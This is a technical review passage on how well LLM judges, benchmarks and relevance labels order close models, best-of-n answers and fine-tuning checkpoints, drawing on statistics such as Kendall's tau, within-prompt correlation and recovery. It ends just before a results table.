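Recent papers typically report improvements of about 2 points on most of these evaluators. For pairs of models closer than that, length-controlled AlpacaEval has a tau of 0.20, so it orders about 60% of them correctly, compared with 93% of all pairs. Arena-Hard's tau falls from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.21 for these close ones. The 2-point cutoff makes MT-Bench look much better than the others, because its judge scores answers on a ten-point scale, where 2 points is a very large gap. No two models were as much as 5 points apart. Typical improvements on MT-Bench are about 0.5 points, and for pairs closer than that, its tau is 0.35.

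The values for the smallest gaps are unreliable because few pairs are that close. Xu and colleagues do not report the number of pairs behind each value, though they omitted WildBench values based on fewer than 15. On MixEval-Hard, tau for gaps under 0.3 points is exactly −1, which means every such pair was in the wrong order. That is likely only if there were very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, a tau of 0.207 requires at least 53 pairs if there are no ties. With 53 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.47. Agreement on these pairs is clearly much lower than over all pairs, but its exact level is uncertain.

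Errors of constant size could produce this drop, so it does not necessarily mean that judges are worse at comparing close models. Xu and colleagues list AlpacaEval win rates for 20 models, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. If length-controlled scores have the same spread, and the errors are normal, independent and just large enough to give the overall tau of 0.87, the expected tau is 0.23 for gaps under 2 points, 0.49 under 5 and 0.71 under 10. The measured values are 0.20, 0.52 and 0.73. Errors that hardly affect the full ranking can therefore explain the low agreement on close pairs.

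### One reference model or several

AlpacaEval compares each model with a single reference model, which could make it less able to separate close models. If the reference is much stronger than both tested models, it wins nearly every comparison and both models' win rates are close to zero. If the reference closely resembles a tested model, the judge may be unable to tell their answers apart.

Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval with 20 reference models, grouped into four tiers by Arena score. The choice of reference made little difference on close pairs. For gaps under 2 points, the average tau was between −0.01 and 0.14 in every tier, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 over all pairs. Choosing a reference at random for each prompt, which takes the same number of comparisons, gave values between 0.04 and 0.08. A team that compares its ten checkpoints with one fixed model probably can't make up for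 a weak judge by changing that model.

WildBench compares each model with three references and averages the results. For gaps under 2 points, the average has a tau of 0.46, while the references used separately give −0.43, −0.33 and 0.00. Xu and colleagues conclude that combining references helps, but the scores they publish for the 21 models show that the 0.46 comes from only 11 pairs. WildBench ordered eight of them correctly, and coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time. The values for the separate references come from six to nine pairs each.

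### Restricting pairs by the human gap

Gao and colleagues instead chose pairs that were close in the human ranking. They took 18 models from Arena's ranking of July 30, 2024, and had twelve judge models rank them on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts. They computed tau over pairs whose Arena ratings differed by no more than a threshold, and lowered the threshold in steps until only 5% of pairs remained. They also dropped every pair whose 95% confidence intervals on Arena overlapped, because the human order of such a pair might be wrong.

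Agreement fell sharply for almost all the judges when the models were close in quality. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau was 0.25 lower for pairs about 40 Arena points apart. At that distance, voters who pick a winner choose the better model 56% of the time. GPT-4o's tau over all pairs was 0.75 when it just chose the better of two answers, so a drop of 0.25 would leave about 0.50, or roughly three correct pairs out of four. The sample of closest pairs is again small, because 5% of the 153 pairs that 18 models form is about eight.

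Removing pairs of models with overlapping intervals makes the human order more trustworthy, but it excludes the pairs with the closest scores. If two models each have a margin of error of 10 points, they must be more than 20 points apart to be included. These results therefore cannot show how well a judge ranks checkpoints that differ by a few Arena points.

### What each restriction measures

One study restricts pairs by the judge's score gap to show how far to trust a small lead on the judge, while the other restricts them by the human gap to show whether the judge can detect a small real difference. The two sets of pairs can differ considerably. The three close pairs that WildBench misordered were 15, 21 and 33 points apart on Arena, so voters separated these models more clearly than the judge did.

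The same lead in a judge's scores is also weaker evidence between checkpoints than between different models. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, scores one candidate 5 points above another. If the candidates come from a leaderboard where quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher-scoring one is better 87% of the time. If they are checkpoints whose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, it is better only 65% of the time, because a 5-point lead between such similar candidates is mostly error.

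By contrast, when the true gap is 5 points, the judge orders the pair correctly 88% of the time in both sets. Accuracy at a given human gap therefore applies to checkpoints as long as the judge's errors stay the same size, and it underestimates the judge's accuracy if the checkpoints share some of those errors. Accuracy at a given gap in the judge's scores does not carry over. A team that relies on a validation study showing that 5-point leads in the judge's scores are usually right could be much too confident about a 5-point lead between two of its checkpoints.

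### How noise in the human ranking lowers agreement

Human scores have sampling error too, so even a perfect judge would disagree with them at times. If the human errors are independent of the judge's errors, then

measured correlation = judge's correlation with true quality × human scores' correlation with true quality

For example, suppose the true Arena scores of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each checkpoint has about 4,000 votes. The margin of error is then about 10 points, or a standard error of 5.1. The human scores' correlation with true quality is 5/√(5² + 5.1²), or 0.70, so even a perfect judge would have a measured correlation of only 0.70 and a tau of 0.49. A judge whose true correlation is 0.80 would look much worse than it is, with a measured correlation of 0.56 and a tau of 0.38.

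Kocmi and colleagues' data show how much a metric's measured accuracy depends on the human ratings. They used a statistical test to find the pairs that human raters clearly separated, then measured each metric's accuracy on those pairs alone. The last row of the table follows from the others by subtraction.

| Pairs of translation systems | Number | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
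| Human difference significant (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Human difference highly significant (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Significant, but not highly | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Not significant | 1,627 | 70% | 60% |

COMET's accuracy rises from 83.4% to 96.5% when the unclear pairs are removed. Part of the increase comes from removing pairs that people ranked largely by chance, and the rest from removing pairs that were harder because they really were closer in quality. The 541 pairs in the fourth row make it easier to separate these two effects, because people found a real but modest difference there. BLEU still gets about a quarter of them wrong. Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of those errors, since COMET gets 91% right on the same pairs and ratings.

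Human rankings can disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models and imitated AlpacaEval with people as the judge, ranking the models by their win rates against each of ten reference models in turn. The tau between these rankings and Arena's official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, and was lowest for the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its reference. They see this as evidence against relying on one reference. But each reference had only 3,448 to 7,387 votes, or about 55 to 117 per opponent if the votes were evenly spread. With 100 votes, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so sampling noise probably explains a large part of the disagreement.

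### Five judges on the same votes

In most validations, the judge reads the benchmark's prompts while Arena's voters write their own, so some disagreement could come from the prompts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed this difference by giving five judges 4,000 Arena comparisons on which people had already voted. They showed the judges the answers in both orders and registered their hypotheses in advance. The comparisons covered nine strong models from 2025, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the bottom. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, 33 had votes, about 120 each.

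Han and Kim predicted that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67, and the judges differed widely. The voters had a statistically significant preference on 23 pairs. For those pairs, the last column of the table shows how often each judge agreed with the voters when its own preference was also significant.

| Judge | Tau with voters | Pairs in a different order | Significant preferences that match |
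|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

The more capable judges did not match the voters most closely. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may apply different criteria, such as giving more weight to correctness than to presentation, but they did not test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. A ranking of nine models is a coarse measure. For every judge, the observed tau was within the range that random errors at that judge's error rate would produce, so tau alone can't show whether the errors were systematic.

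Other results suggest that many were. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts per pair and checked whether the judge reached the voters' conclusion in at least 95% of the samples. On the 23 pairs where voters favored one model by at least 60% to 40%, Haiku and Flash-Lite succeeded on 22 with only 25 verdicts per pair. Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every sample size they could be tested on. If random noise were the only problem, larger samples would have helped more.

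The judges' rankings were also biased by company. Sonnet and Opus ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh, and both judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Checkpoints from one run would probably share much of this error, so it would matter less when comparing them.

Using a second judge from another company was only a partial check. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including the one they got wrong. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of its errors, but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. On individual comparisons where none of the three cheaper judges called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened 3.5% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice, and one vote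 per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with people on individual answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this agreement for 21 judges on three benchmarks, and the order of the judges changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench's human preferences but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge recognizes objectively correct answers.

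Part of the reason is that the judges scored close together on MT-Bench. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences moved a judge many places in the ranking. On JudgeBench, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge's accuracy on individual answers also may not predict how accurately it ranks models. When Gao and colleagues ordered judges by each measure, the two orders differed substantially, even with the same answers from the same models.

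### The best search systems

Search researchers have a similar problem because a new system usually has to beat the few best existing ones. They rank systems by how many relevant documents each one finds, using relevance labels that people, or now LLMs, assign. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compared rankings based on GPT-4's labels with rankings based on human labels for five years of a search competition, with 35 to 100 systems per year.

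With NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results, the two rankings had a tau of 0.80 to 0.90. A variant of tau that gives more weight to errors among the top systems was lower every year, by 0.01 to 0.08 with NDCG and by 0.08 to 0.15 with average precision, another common measure. Overall agreement therefore overstates how well GPT-4's labels identify the best systems, though only modestly with NDCG. A third measure of agreement, which depends mainly on the first three or four places, ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 with NDCG, so the top of the ranking was nearly right in some years.

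Otero and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's labels and human labels showed the same statistically significant differences between systems. GPT-4 had labeled many more queries than people had, so they repeated the test with equal numbers of queries. With NDCG, GPT-4's labels still showed a significant difference for 36% to 67% of the system pairs for which human labels showed none. Some of these differences may be real, because the human labels covered only 43 to 82 queries a year. But a significance test on a judge's scores accounts only for the choice of queries or prompts, so a judge's bias toward one system can also appear as a significant difference.

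### Variants of one system

No published study appears to have compared a judge's ranking of one run's checkpoints with a human ranking. All the results so far concern separately developed models or systems, so they are only indirect evidence about checkpoints. Two studies come somewhat closer because they compare versions of the same system.

Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with people on 99.4% of 161 pairs where people saw a significant difference between Microsoft's best translation model from the previous year and its latest improved version. On 246 pairs that compared the latest model with another company's system, BLEU agreed with people on only 90.7%. This gap is consistent with the idea that similar systems share most of BLEU's errors, but the comparison is biased because Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to send for human evaluation. A better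 model with a lower BLEU score never reached the raters. Nearly every new model in the data had already beaten the old one on BLEU, so BLEU was right whenever people also preferred the new model. Kocmi and colleagues take the 99.4% figure as a sign that BLEU had led the company to reject real improvements.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, ran a controlled experiment without this selection. They put the top 100 results of a simple search engine in the best possible order according to human relevance labels. They made five worse versions by swapping one or two results near the top with results near the bottom. All six versions differed significantly from one another by the human labels. Three Gemini models then judged these versions along with eight real search systems, seven of which used language models to order the results.

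Over all 14 systems, the judges hardly agreed with people, with a tau of 0.03 to 0.14. The main reason was a strong bias toward systems that used language models. On the 2019 queries, with human labels, the best possible order had an NDCG of 0.89 and the best of these systems had 0.75. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores were 0.86 and 0.95, which put the system above the best possible order.

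Among the six versions of the same results, however, tau was 0.60 on the 2019 queries and 0.87 on the 2020 queries for all three judges. The judges were therefore much better at ranking within one family than across different systems, as one would expect if their bias was mostly shared within the family. Of the 30 pairs from the two years, each judge correctly ordered all 24 with a human gap above 0.03 but got four of the six closer pairs wrong. All three judges made the same four errors, so a majority vote would not have helped.

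The experiment is probably easier for judges than a real choice between checkpoints. The six versions contained the same documents and differed only in the position of two or four of them, so almost nothing except quality could affect the judges' scores. In a real training run, the checkpoints' answers can also change in length, format and tone, and those changes can affect the scores.

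## Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Picking one of several answers to the same prompt is another choice among close candidates, and researchers have studied it in more detail. In best-of-n selection, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) defines it, a model writes n candidate answers to a question and a selection procedure returns one of them. In the simplest version, a judge scores every answer and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

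Choosing among answers to the same prompt resembles checkpoint selection because the answers are often close in quality and only their order matters. The main difference is that the judge scores each answer once, while a checkpoint's score is an average over many prompts. Suppose the quality of answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 10 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.32. Now suppose the same judge scores checkpoints whose average quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. If its errors are independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over 500 prompts reduces their standard deviation to 1.3 points, and the correlation is 0.60. But if the judge also has a bias for or against each checkpoint that recurs on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation can't exceed 0.45 however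 many prompts are used.

### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two of the four answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with a reference label for each answer.

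Over all the answers, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.47, which many teams would consider good enough. To see where it came from, Landesberg split each score into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + the answer's deviation from that average

The labels can likewise be split into a prompt average and each answer's deviation from it. Some prompts lead to poor answers from every model, and this shows up in both the judge's and the labels' prompt averages. Only the deviations matter for selection, because all four candidates share the same prompt average. The within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between the judge's deviations and the labels' deviations, was 0.27.

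Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. From these figures, we can calculate that the prompt averages had a correlation of about 0.53, and that the overall correlation breaks down as follows:

√(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

Agreement about which answer is better therefore contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that guessed at random within each prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that ordered the answers perfectly could reach only 0.63. Pooling prompts has the same effect here as pooling checkpoints from several runs.

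The judge's choices were correspondingly weak. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Its recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieved, was 21% (95% confidence interval 19% to 23%).

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined a machine translation metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Its within-sentence correlation with human ratings is zero. Yet over all English-to-German translations in the 2024 WMT data, its correlation was 0.26, higher than BLEU's 0.15, because it predicted which sentences were hard to translate.

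### Where the reference labels come from

The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, but the labels are not human votes. Landesberg took the labels from an earlier data release, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored every answer in it. A recovery of 21% therefore measures how well the judge finds the answers GPT-5 prefers, and people might prefer different ones.

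It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, but Landesberg and Narayan name GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reports that the judge in the public repository is also GPT-4.1-nano. In a separate test by Landesberg on 40 prompts, GPT-5's scores recovered 80% of the possible gain, which suggests that a weaker model produced the main scores.

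Selection was also weak when the labels did not come from GPT-5. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 math problems with 32 answers each, labeling each answer as correct or incorrect. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

### Ties from coarse scores

The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the labels tied in only 16%. When the judge scored one answer higher, its choice matched the labels 68% of the time. With each tie counted as a coin flip, its accuracy was only 55%.

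Landesberg illustrates the loss in quality from tied scores with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system must choose at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, even though one answer is clearly better.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested how the scoring format affects ties. Three judges scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, with GPT-4's scores as the reference. The ranges in the table cover the three judges.

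| Scoring format | Prompts with a tie for first place | Judge's choice is also the reference's best |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Random choice | – | 36% |

The 100-point scale was better than the others, but the judges used at most 37 of its 101 values, mostly multiples of five. It produced about as many ties as a scale with 7 to 10 equally used values would.

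Kendall's tau-b, the variant that adjusts for ties, can hide this problem. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B and rejects C. Tau-b is 0.82, but a system that uses this judge picks A only half the time. In Gondara and colleagues' data, tau-b ranked the accept-or-reject format first for two of the three judges, even though that format left the most choices to chance.

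### How obviously bad answers inflate agreement

Landesberg's data also include a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding these answers made the same judge look much better.

| Measure | Four similar answers | With the bad answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on pairs the judge did not tie | 68% | 88% |
| Recovery | 21% | 67% |

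The judge still agreed with the labels on 68% of the pairs drawn from the four similar answers. It was right on 98% of the pairs that included a bad answer, which raised its overall agreement. The outliers in translation rankings inflated correlations in the same way.

Recovery rises too, because a random choice now returns the bad answer one time in five, which lowers the baseline. The judge almost always rejects the bad answer, so its choices are nearly the same as before. If the bad answer is seven times as far below the average of the other four as the best answer is above it, the lower baseline alone raises recovery from 21% to 67%. A recovery figure is therefore useful only if the test candidates are as close in quality as the ones the team will choose among.

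Sood's analysis of a small public sample shows that ties also depend on how close the candidates are. The judge tied 12 of 14 pairs of answers from the same model with the same instructions, but only 2 of 20 pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. A judge that rarely ties on a varied test set could therefore tie much more often on the outputs of neighboring checkpoints.

### Recovery for five judges

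Landesberg had five other judges score a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% | 61% |

The selection-gain formula, in which recovery equals the correlation within the candidate set, fits these results well. Its predictions are off by 3.5 percentage points on average and by 6 at most. With only 500 prompts, sampling error alone could explain differences of that size. GPT-5.2's lead is probably exaggerated because its predecessor produced the labels.

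The formula fits other data less well. In two tests of 300 prompts each, the within-prompt correlation was about 0.62 or 0.63, but recovery was 87% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, which had four candidates per prompt, and 50% on HelpSteer2, which had two.

Ties can make the formula fail, because it assumes normally distributed scores without ties. Suppose one judge always scores the best of four answers highest and ties the other three, while a second always scores the worst answer lowest and ties the other three. If quality is normally distributed, both judges have a within-prompt correlation of 0.69, but the first recovers 100% of the possible gain and the second only 33%. The judge in Landesberg's main test may be more like the second. In Sood's sample of the same data release, 61% of the scores were exactly 85 out of 100, so the judge could pick out poor answers but rarely separated good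 ones. This could explain why it recovered 21% of the possible gain when the formula predicts 27%.

Landesberg's closest test to choosing among checkpoints used four answers from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2's scores were the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2%. This pilot had just 24 prompts, so if its sampling error is like that of the main test, the margin on recovery is about 30 percentage points either way. The result is then compatible with the 29% the formula predicts.

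### Comparing answers in pairs

When a judge's scores are too coarse to separate two answers, asking it directly which is better might recover the lost information. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in choosing between two answers rose from 21% to 61%. Where the scores had tied but the labels had not, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time.

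Part of this gain may come from a better judge. Landesberg says GPT-5 produced both the comparisons and the scores, but if the scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, both the format and the judge changed. GPT-5 would also have been comparing answers against its own labels.

The gain did not appear in a stricter test in which each judge scored four candidate answers separately and also compared all six pairs.

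| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six pairs | Recovery from four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26% | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% | 73% |

Comparing four pairs used about as many tokens as scoring, and comparing all six used more than twice as many. The samples are too small to show that comparisons are worse than scoring, but there was no sign of the large improvement seen with two candidates.

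Results from other studies are also mixed. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reported 86% accuracy for comparisons and 59% for separate scores on 500 pairs of solutions, but found comparisons unreliable in subjective domains. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, comparisons raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two formats.

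Scoring answers separately may give some of the same benefit as comparing them. A judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, is more accurate, mainly because it produces fewer ties. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), separate scores averaged this way did at least as well as comparisons. Landesberg instead averaged five repeated scores per answer. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48% to 51%.

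A comparison that forces a choice can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when two answers' separate scores were nearly equal, judges often reversed their choice on repetition. The order of the answers can also affect the choice. Gondara and colleagues compared every pair once, always showing the earlier-listed answer first. With four candidates and no position bias, a judge would choose the answer in any given list position for about 25% of prompts. One judge chose the last answer on the list for 45% of prompts, and another chose the first for 68%.

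### Why recalibration does not help

Teams often correct a judge's scores by fitting a curve that converts them to the scale of the reference labels. If the curve always rises, the answers keep the same order and the same ties, so the correction can't change which answer wins. The usual method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls but can have flat parts, so it may create new ties but can't reverse the order of two answers.

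Landesberg applied this correction to the five judges. It increased the overall correlation by about 23% on average, because the converted scores followed the labels more closely across prompts. Recovery barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points.

A correction that also uses answer length can reorder candidates, because two answers with the same score may differ in length. This correction broke many ties and raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points, but the resulting preferences were less reliable, with agreement on untied pairs falling by 3.7 percentage points.

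### Choosing among successive versions

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) studied candidates that, like checkpoints, form a sequence. A model converted an image of a table into HTML, then revised the HTML seven times using a judge's feedback. Kim measured the quality of all eight versions by comparing them with the correct table, without human or LLM judgment. The test covered 476 financial tables and 272 tables from other documents.

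The judge rated 49% of the pairs of differing versions as ties for the financial tables and 38% for the others. With ties broken at random, Kim's averages imply that the judge recovered about 2% of the possible gain over a random choice for the financial tables and 13% for the others. Other judges tied far less often but still ranked the versions no better than chance, so ties were only part of the problem. A knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons did not beat random selection either. When Kim repeated the tournament on 40 tables, the same version won only about a fifth of the time.

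The tie-breaking rule greatly affected recovery. The financial tables tended to get worse with each revision, so keeping the earliest of the tied versions raised recovery to 25%, while keeping the latest lowered it to −11%. Similarly, if a team always keeps the latest of several tied checkpoints, its result depends on whether the run was still improving, which the judge's scores did not establish.

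## Checkpoints of one run: real differences and noise

If one checkpoint of a run scores two points higher than another, the model may have improved between them, or the score may have moved by chance. Researchers can tell which if they have an answer key, by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and testing it on another. Their results suggest that checkpoints of a run do differ in quality, but that many of these differences are between early and late checkpoints. Among late checkpoints, a small lead is often mostly due to chance.

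### What a score difference can reflect

A difference in score between checkpoints can reflect a lasting change in ability, which would also appear on new prompts of the same kind. For example, the email model may have learned to ask customers for a missing order number. A difference can also come from changes on the test prompts that do not carry over to others. Further training alters some borderline answers, and by chance, more of them may improve than get worse on a given set of prompts. Finally, the model picks its words partly at random and the judge's verdicts vary, so a checkpoint's score can change when the team repeats the test on the same prompts.

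For a single prompt, the difference between two checkpoints' scores is

difference = a + v + e

where a is the lasting change, v is the item-specific change, which varies from prompt to prompt, and e is the randomness, which varies with every repetition. Averaged over n prompts with r answers to each, the difference has a standard error of

√((var(v) + var(e)/r) / n)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, v has a standard deviation of 10 points and e has one of 20.

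| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 points |
| 500 | 5 | 0.6 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.45 points |

The last two rows use the same number of answers, but new prompts help more because repeating prompts does not reduce the item-specific part. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tests each checkpoint with eight attempts at each of 96 games in a simulated household. It computes margins of error from the 96 per-game averages rather than the 768 separate attempts, since more attempts at the same games reveal little about new ones.

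When a judge scores the checkpoints, even a difference that recurs on new prompts is hard to interpret, because it may reflect a bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers. The clearest evidence about checkpoints therefore comes from tasks with an answer key.

One run from the same paper shows a real change followed by noise. The run trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and the checkpoint from each epoch was tested on the same 3,000 held-out questions.

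| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.4% | 49.3% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The rise of 6.3 points between the first and third epochs is too large to be chance, but the last five checkpoints are within 1 point of one another. If exactly one of two equally good checkpoints is right on a share f of n questions, their difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(f/n). With f = 10% and n = 3,000, that is 0.6 points, and the scores of five equally good checkpoints would typically span about 1 point. The top score in the sixth epoch is therefore little reason to prefer that checkpoint.

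### Why ten checkpoints offer less choice than ten models

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, so neighboring checkpoints share nearly all their training. Developers also usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which makes the last updates small. A checkpoint that follows a good one is therefore probably good too.

To see how much this reduces the choice, suppose the qualities of every two candidates have a correlation of ρ. The part of quality that all the candidates share cannot affect which one is best, so the best candidate's expected lead over the average is

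expected lead = m × sd × √(1 − ρ)

Here m is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, and sd is the standard deviation of quality among unrelated candidates. The best of ten unrelated models is expected to beat the average by 1.54 standard deviations. If quality has a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints, the best of ten checkpoints leads by only 0.49, less than the 0.56 for the better of two unrelated models. The 0.9 is only an illustration, and in a real run the correlation would be higher between neighboring checkpoints than between distant ones.

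Saving checkpoints more often therefore adds many candidates that differ little from each other. Each additional test still adds new random error, which gives another checkpoint the chance to score high by luck.

The first checkpoints of a run are probably worse than the later ones, so a team can avoid them without any testing by keeping the last checkpoint. A selection rule is worth using only if it does better than that.

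### Signal and noise in a benchmark

Researchers who compare training datasets usually regard the movement between checkpoints as pure noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks let developers train small models on several datasets and use the results to choose the data for a large model. They defined three quantities for each benchmark:

noise = standard deviation of the scores of a run's last n checkpoints / their mean

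signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean model score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is the range of scores across separately trained models with similar computing budgets, divided by their mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of scores across the last checkpoints of one run, divided by their mean score. For example, if the models score from 30% to 50% with a mean of 40%, the signal is 0.5. If the last checkpoints of a run also average 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the noise is 0.01 and the ratio of signal to noise is 50.

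Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying either the initial weights or the order of the data. Benchmarks with more noise among the last checkpoints varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). The last checkpoints of a single run can therefore be used to estimate how much a benchmark's results depend on chance in training, without repeating the run.

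The last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model had scores that spanned 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of difficult science questions. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points. A developer who reported the best of the 30 would then get a score about 0.8 points above the average without having improved the model.

The signal-to-noise ratio predicted how useful a benchmark is for choosing data. Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 datasets with small models of 60 million to 750 million parameters, then compared the ranking with one from models of about 1 billion parameters. They call the share of dataset pairs that both rankings order the same way decision accuracy, which is Kendall's tau on a different scale. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, while signal or noise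 alone predicted it poorly.

That correlation applies to choices between datasets, not between checkpoints. A ratio of 50 means that separate models differ far more than the late checkpoints of a run do, but it does not show whether the small differences between checkpoints are real. Suppose two benchmarks have the same ratio, but the checkpoints' differences reappear on new questions for one and are random for the other. Both would be equally good for choosing data, but only the first could help a team choose a checkpoint. A benchmark that gave every checkpoint of a run the same score would have an infinite ratio, although it could not distinguish any two of them.

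A proxy's success at ranking widely different models therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish checkpoints of one run. Even among the 50 same-size variants that Zeng and colleagues studied, the better predictors of results after fine-tuning were less reliable when the true results were close.

### Choosing by accuracy on held-out questions

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu tested whether the differences within a run are large and stable enough to be useful. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters on small sets of math or commonsense questions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. Their original collection had 75 runs with 1,038 checkpoints. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points in test accuracy, which seems more than large enough for selection to be useful.

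Their main analysis used the 60 math runs. They used three selection rules to choose checkpoints based on 32 to about 310 validation questions, then tested each chosen checkpoint on separate questions, either 1,319 grade-school problems or 500 harder ones. The models always gave their most likely answer and a program compared it with the answer key, so generation and judging added almost no randomness.

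The first rule keeps the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers. The second finds the answer that most checkpoints gave to each question and keeps the checkpoint that gave these answers most often, so it needs no answer key. The third keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table shows the effects on test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

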